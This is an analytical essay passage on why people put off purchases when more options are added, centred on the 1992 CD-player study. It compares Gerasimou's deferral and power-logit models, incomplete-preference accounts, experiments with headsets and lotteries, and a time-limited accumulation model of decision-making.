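Using Shafir and Cheek's approach, researchers could first ask people how attractive they find each product and how hard it is to choose between them. They could then use the pairs rated both attractive and difficult to test whether adding a second option makes people more likely to wait. They would need to measure difficulty separately from waiting, because otherwise they could explain away any failure to find the effect by saying the choice hadn't been hard enough.

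## What a theory of preference must change to fit the result

Many replications have failed, so the 1992 percentages may not describe how people generally behave. They are still a useful test for theories of choice, because any theory that fits them has to drop something economists usually assume. Such a theory has to predict that 34% of people wait when the shop has only the Sony, 46% when it also has the good Aiwa, and 24% when it also has the inferior one.

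Letting tastes vary at random cannot explain the result, because every random utility model implies regularity, so adding a second player cannot make shoppers more likely to wait. A theory could instead let the value of waiting depend on what the shop is selling, allow for shoppers who cannot rank the two players, or let the value of each player depend on what it is offered with.

To fit the result, a theory could let the value of waiting depend on what the shop is selling, allow for shoppers who cannot rank the two players, or let the value of each player depend on which other players are on offer.

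### Letting the value of waiting change

The standard logit, or Luce model, gives waiting a fixed value, so it predicts that only about 20% of shoppers will wait when both players are on sale.

In the March 2026 version of his paper, Gerasimou keeps fixed values for the products but lets the value of deferral vary. If A is the set of products on offer and D(A) is the value of deferring when facing that set, then:

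P(defer) = D(A) / [D(A) + total value of the products in A]

He does not apply this to the CD players, so the figures below are new calculations from the 1992 percentages. If each player has a value of 1, D is 0.52 when only the Sony is on sale, as in the standard logit. When both players are on sale, D must be 1.70, because 1.70 divided by 3.70 is 46%.

Gerasimou interprets D as a measure of how hard the decision is. In his model, deferral rises only if D grows by a larger percentage than the total value of the products. Adding the Aiwa doubles that total but more than triples D, so deferral rises. A new product that is far better than the old one can therefore reduce deferral even if it gives people more to compare.

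D can take any value for any set, so the model can match any rate of deferral. A D of 1.70, for example, only restates the 46% deferral rate. The model's main restriction is that the relative popularity of two products must be the same in every set that contains both. The CD player study can't test this, because it offered the Sony and the good Aiwa together in only one set.

If hardly anyone bought the inferior Aiwa, its value was close to zero and D was about 0.32, lower than when the Sony was alone. Gerasimou also considers models in which D never falls as options are added, and this drop is a difficulty for them. They could produce 24% waiting only if about 29% of respondents bought the inferior player, which is hard to believe.

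### Working out the difficulty from the products

Gerasimou's *power logit* is more informative because it derives D from the values of the products. If v(a) is the value of product a, then:

P(choose a) = [v(a) / total value of the products in A]^p

The power p is at least 1, and the remaining probability goes to deferral. When p is 2, people behave as if they compare the products twice and buy only if they prefer the same one both times. If the Sony and the Aiwa are equally good, each has a one-in-two chance of being preferred each time and a one-in-four chance of being preferred both times. The model therefore predicts that 25% buy the Sony, 25% buy the Aiwa and 50% defer.

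That is close to the reported 27%, 27% and 46%, and a p of 1.89 fits them exactly. The same p gives 24% deferral with the inferior Aiwa if that player is worth about 18% as much as the Sony. This is only a modest success, because matching two deferral rates took two adjustable numbers.

The model fails when the Sony is the only player on offer. Its share of the total value is then 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the model predicts that everyone will buy it, but 34% of people in the study did not.

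Gerasimou builds in this prediction deliberately. Under one of his axioms, people are certain to choose when they have a single option, and only then. He admits that the axiom is sometimes "descriptively invalid", but he wants to separate the difficulty of choosing from other reasons for deferring, such as disliking the product. The paper's only remedy is to return to the general model, which allows a positive D for a single product but does not explain why D would be positive.

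A theory in which 34% of shoppers would wait whatever the shop offered, and the rest follow the power logit, does not fit all the results. With a p of about 1.29, it gives 46% waiting when both good players are on sale. But it also implies that at least 34% would wait when the second player is the inferior Aiwa, and only 24% did.

To explain that drop, a theory probably has to let the inferior Aiwa make the Sony more attractive, so that a product's value depends on the other options. An experiment by Simonson and Tversky, described in *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019), also supports this. In it, 36% of people chose a nice pen over $6. When a less attractive pen was also available, only 2% took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%.

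Gerasimou tested his models on data from *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016), in which 58 people chose between popular films or deferred. A logit with a fixed value of deferral fitted best for 75 of the 100 pairs, by a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. When predicting choices from pairs left out of the estimation, it did better than the power logit on 68 pairs and worse on 17. So this older model was good enough for most of these choices. But every set contained exactly two films, so the data can't show what happens when a second option is added to a single one.

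### Having no ranking

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling. He found two attractive encyclopedias at a bookshop, had trouble choosing between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

Schelling may have had no ranking of the two. Economists usually assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone with *incomplete preferences* does neither for some pairs. This differs from finding the options equally good, because a small improvement to one, like the free drink on the trip to Rome, would not make the person prefer that option.

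Incomplete preferences alone do not lead to deferral, since a shopper who can't rank the players could toss a coin. Costa-Gomes and colleagues use a model that adds a rule: the shopper chooses an option if she ranks it at least as high as everything else on offer, and otherwise defers. A shopper who follows this rule buys the Sony when it is alone or when the other player is clearly worse, and waits when she can't compare it with the good Aiwa, all without contradicting herself.

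To produce the 1992 result, at least 12% of shoppers would have to be like this. The rule still doesn't explain why fewer people waited when they saw the Sony with the inferior Aiwa than when they saw it alone. Anyone who didn't already rank the Sony above waiting has no more reason to buy it after seeing a worse player.

Sen called an incomplete preference *tentative* if the person might reach a ranking with more thought or information, and *assertive* if there is no ranking to find. Waiting makes more sense in the tentative case.

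### Paying to put off a choice

People can defer an imaginary purchase for free, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues attached a fee to deferring. They showed people at the University of St Andrews all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets, which had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every set, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now". A quarter of the participants won a headset from a randomly selected set. Winners who had deferred on that set then had to choose a headset and pay a fee, which was £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

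About a third of those who could defer did so at least once. In the first experiment, they could try the headsets before making their final choice, and they deferred on an average of 3.8 sets. In the second, they deferred on an average of 4.8, even though they learned nothing new. This counts against the idea that people defer only to get information, although the lower fee in the second experiment may also have encouraged them.

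People who could defer also seemed more consistent, but most of the gap disappeared after a correction for chance. In that group, 71% never reversed a preference between two headsets, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. People who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the figures were 61% and 57%.

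A personality questionnaire gives somewhat better support for incomplete preferences. Among people who had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third were consistent, compared with 70% of the least indecisive third. When people could defer, the figures were 78% and 72%. Forcing indecisive people to choose may therefore cause some of their apparent inconsistency, although here too those who deferred had fewer chances to be inconsistent.

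Neither experiment shows whether a second headset increases deferral. The first included sets with a single headset, but 58 people, roughly two in five of those free to defer, deferred on at least one of these sets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people because paying to postpone a choice with only one possible outcome makes no sense. Some may have misunderstood the task, but the power logit does not easily explain why so many people deferred when they had nothing to compare.

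In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 sets of two to four lotteries, with each set shown five times. Deferring gave people no new information and cost them 50 pence or cents if they did it on the decision that counted for payment. In each of the five rounds, about 15% of people deferred at least once.

People deferred mostly on hard choices. They deferred 192 times out of 1,540 on a pair of lotteries with awkward probabilities and no clear winner, but only 13 times on a pair in which one lottery dominated the other. Low payoffs may also have contributed, because the awkward pair had the lowest average payoffs and some people may have felt that choosing wasn't worth the effort.

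Adding options had mixed effects. People deferred 59 times on another hard pair, but only 22 times when the set also included a safer lottery that most cautious people would prefer to both. On an easier pair, adding two lotteries raised deferrals from 13 to 25. Regularity rules out such a rise, but this one was less than one percentage point and may be due to chance.

Participants became more consistent with practice. The share whose choices all fitted a single strict ranking rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last, but the share who deferred hardly changed. Dohmen and Gerasimou see this as possible evidence of assertive incompleteness, since the hard choices stayed hard after repeated thought. Some people may instead have kept avoiding the same tedious calculation.

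### Running out of time

Bhatia and Mullett model how a person reaches a decision instead of starting with a ranking. At each moment, the person thinks about one attribute, such as price, and every option's score rises according to how good the option is on that attribute. Earlier gains fade, each option's score slightly lowers the others, and random noise also affects the scores. The person chooses the first option whose score reaches a threshold. If none reaches it before a time limit, the person defers the choice.

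The choice set matters because people think more often about attributes on which the available options score highly. Suppose an option scores 7 on one attribute and 3 on another. If its rival scores 6.5 and 2.5, and so is worse on both, attention stays mostly on the first attribute and the better option gains an average of 2.28 points per step. If the rival scores 2.5 and 6.5 instead, attention is evenly divided and the gain falls to 2.18. With one setting of the time limit, deferral is 45% in the first case and 56% in the second.

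The same formula would give an option on its own about 2.25 points per step. An inferior rival therefore speeds up the option's gain and a good rival slows it, which matches the order of the three CD player results. This match is only suggestive, because the way options hold each other back could cancel the small benefit of an inferior rival, and a good rival might reach the threshold first and so prevent deferral.

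The film experiment supports the link between deferral and slow decisions. Each person saw the same 100 pairs twice, once with the option to defer and once without. When they had to choose, they took an average of 2.58 seconds on pairs they deferred on in the other round and 1.87 seconds on the rest.

The effect of time pressure is harder for the model to explain. A shorter time limit should by itself produce more deferral, but in studies, time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high. The model could fit those findings if people in a hurry also lowered their threshold and accepted weaker reasons to buy.

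### Does violating regularity show irrationality?

Kruis and colleagues treat regularity as a key assumption of rational choice and count violations of it as irrational. In their model, people break it because they stop deliberating as soon as a single option is left standing. Applied to the CD players, the case for irrationality runs as follows:

1. A rational shopper ranks all the options, and her ranking does not depend on which of them the shop offers.
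2. If everyone chooses by such a ranking, adding an option cannot make more people wait.
3. More people waited when the shop added the Aiwa.
4. Therefore, some of the shoppers were not rational.

The second premise is true by logic alone if waiting means the same thing in both versions of the story. It may mean something different if shoppers infer something from the Aiwa about what else they could find. The third premise depends on a result that has replicated poorly. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion has to hold for only 12% of shoppers.

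The first premise requires that a shopper's values stay the same and that their ranking of the options is complete. A shopper can violate it in two quite different ways, by changing what they value or by being unable to compare some of the options.

Suppose a shopper's values shift with the choice set. She prefers the Sony to waiting when it is the only player offered, but prefers waiting to the Sony when an Aiwa is offered too, even though she has learned nothing from the Aiwa. She has given two answers to the same question, so it is fair to ask which one she means. She may be able to justify both if she finds hard decisions unpleasant, because waiting spares her one only when both players are offered.

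A shopper can prefer each player to waiting and have no view about which player is better, without contradicting herself. It seems too demanding to call her irrational for this, since few people know offhand how much more they would pay for a more sophisticated player.

Her decision to wait is easier to criticise than her preferences. She thinks either player is better than leaving with nothing, so she would do better to toss a coin. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants let a random device choose between two uncertain prospects for them more than once. Waiting is easier to defend if she expects to decide soon and would lose little by the delay. In a one-day sale, she may lose the discount.

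One shopper may have no settled ranking of the two players, while another may come to prefer waiting to either player once she sees both. Both shoppers buy the Sony when it is alone and wait when they see the pair, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the 1992 percentages. A researcher could do so by offering a coin toss to decide which player the shopper buys while both are on the shelf. The first shopper should prefer the toss to waiting, unless she expects to make up her mind soon, and the second should turn it down.
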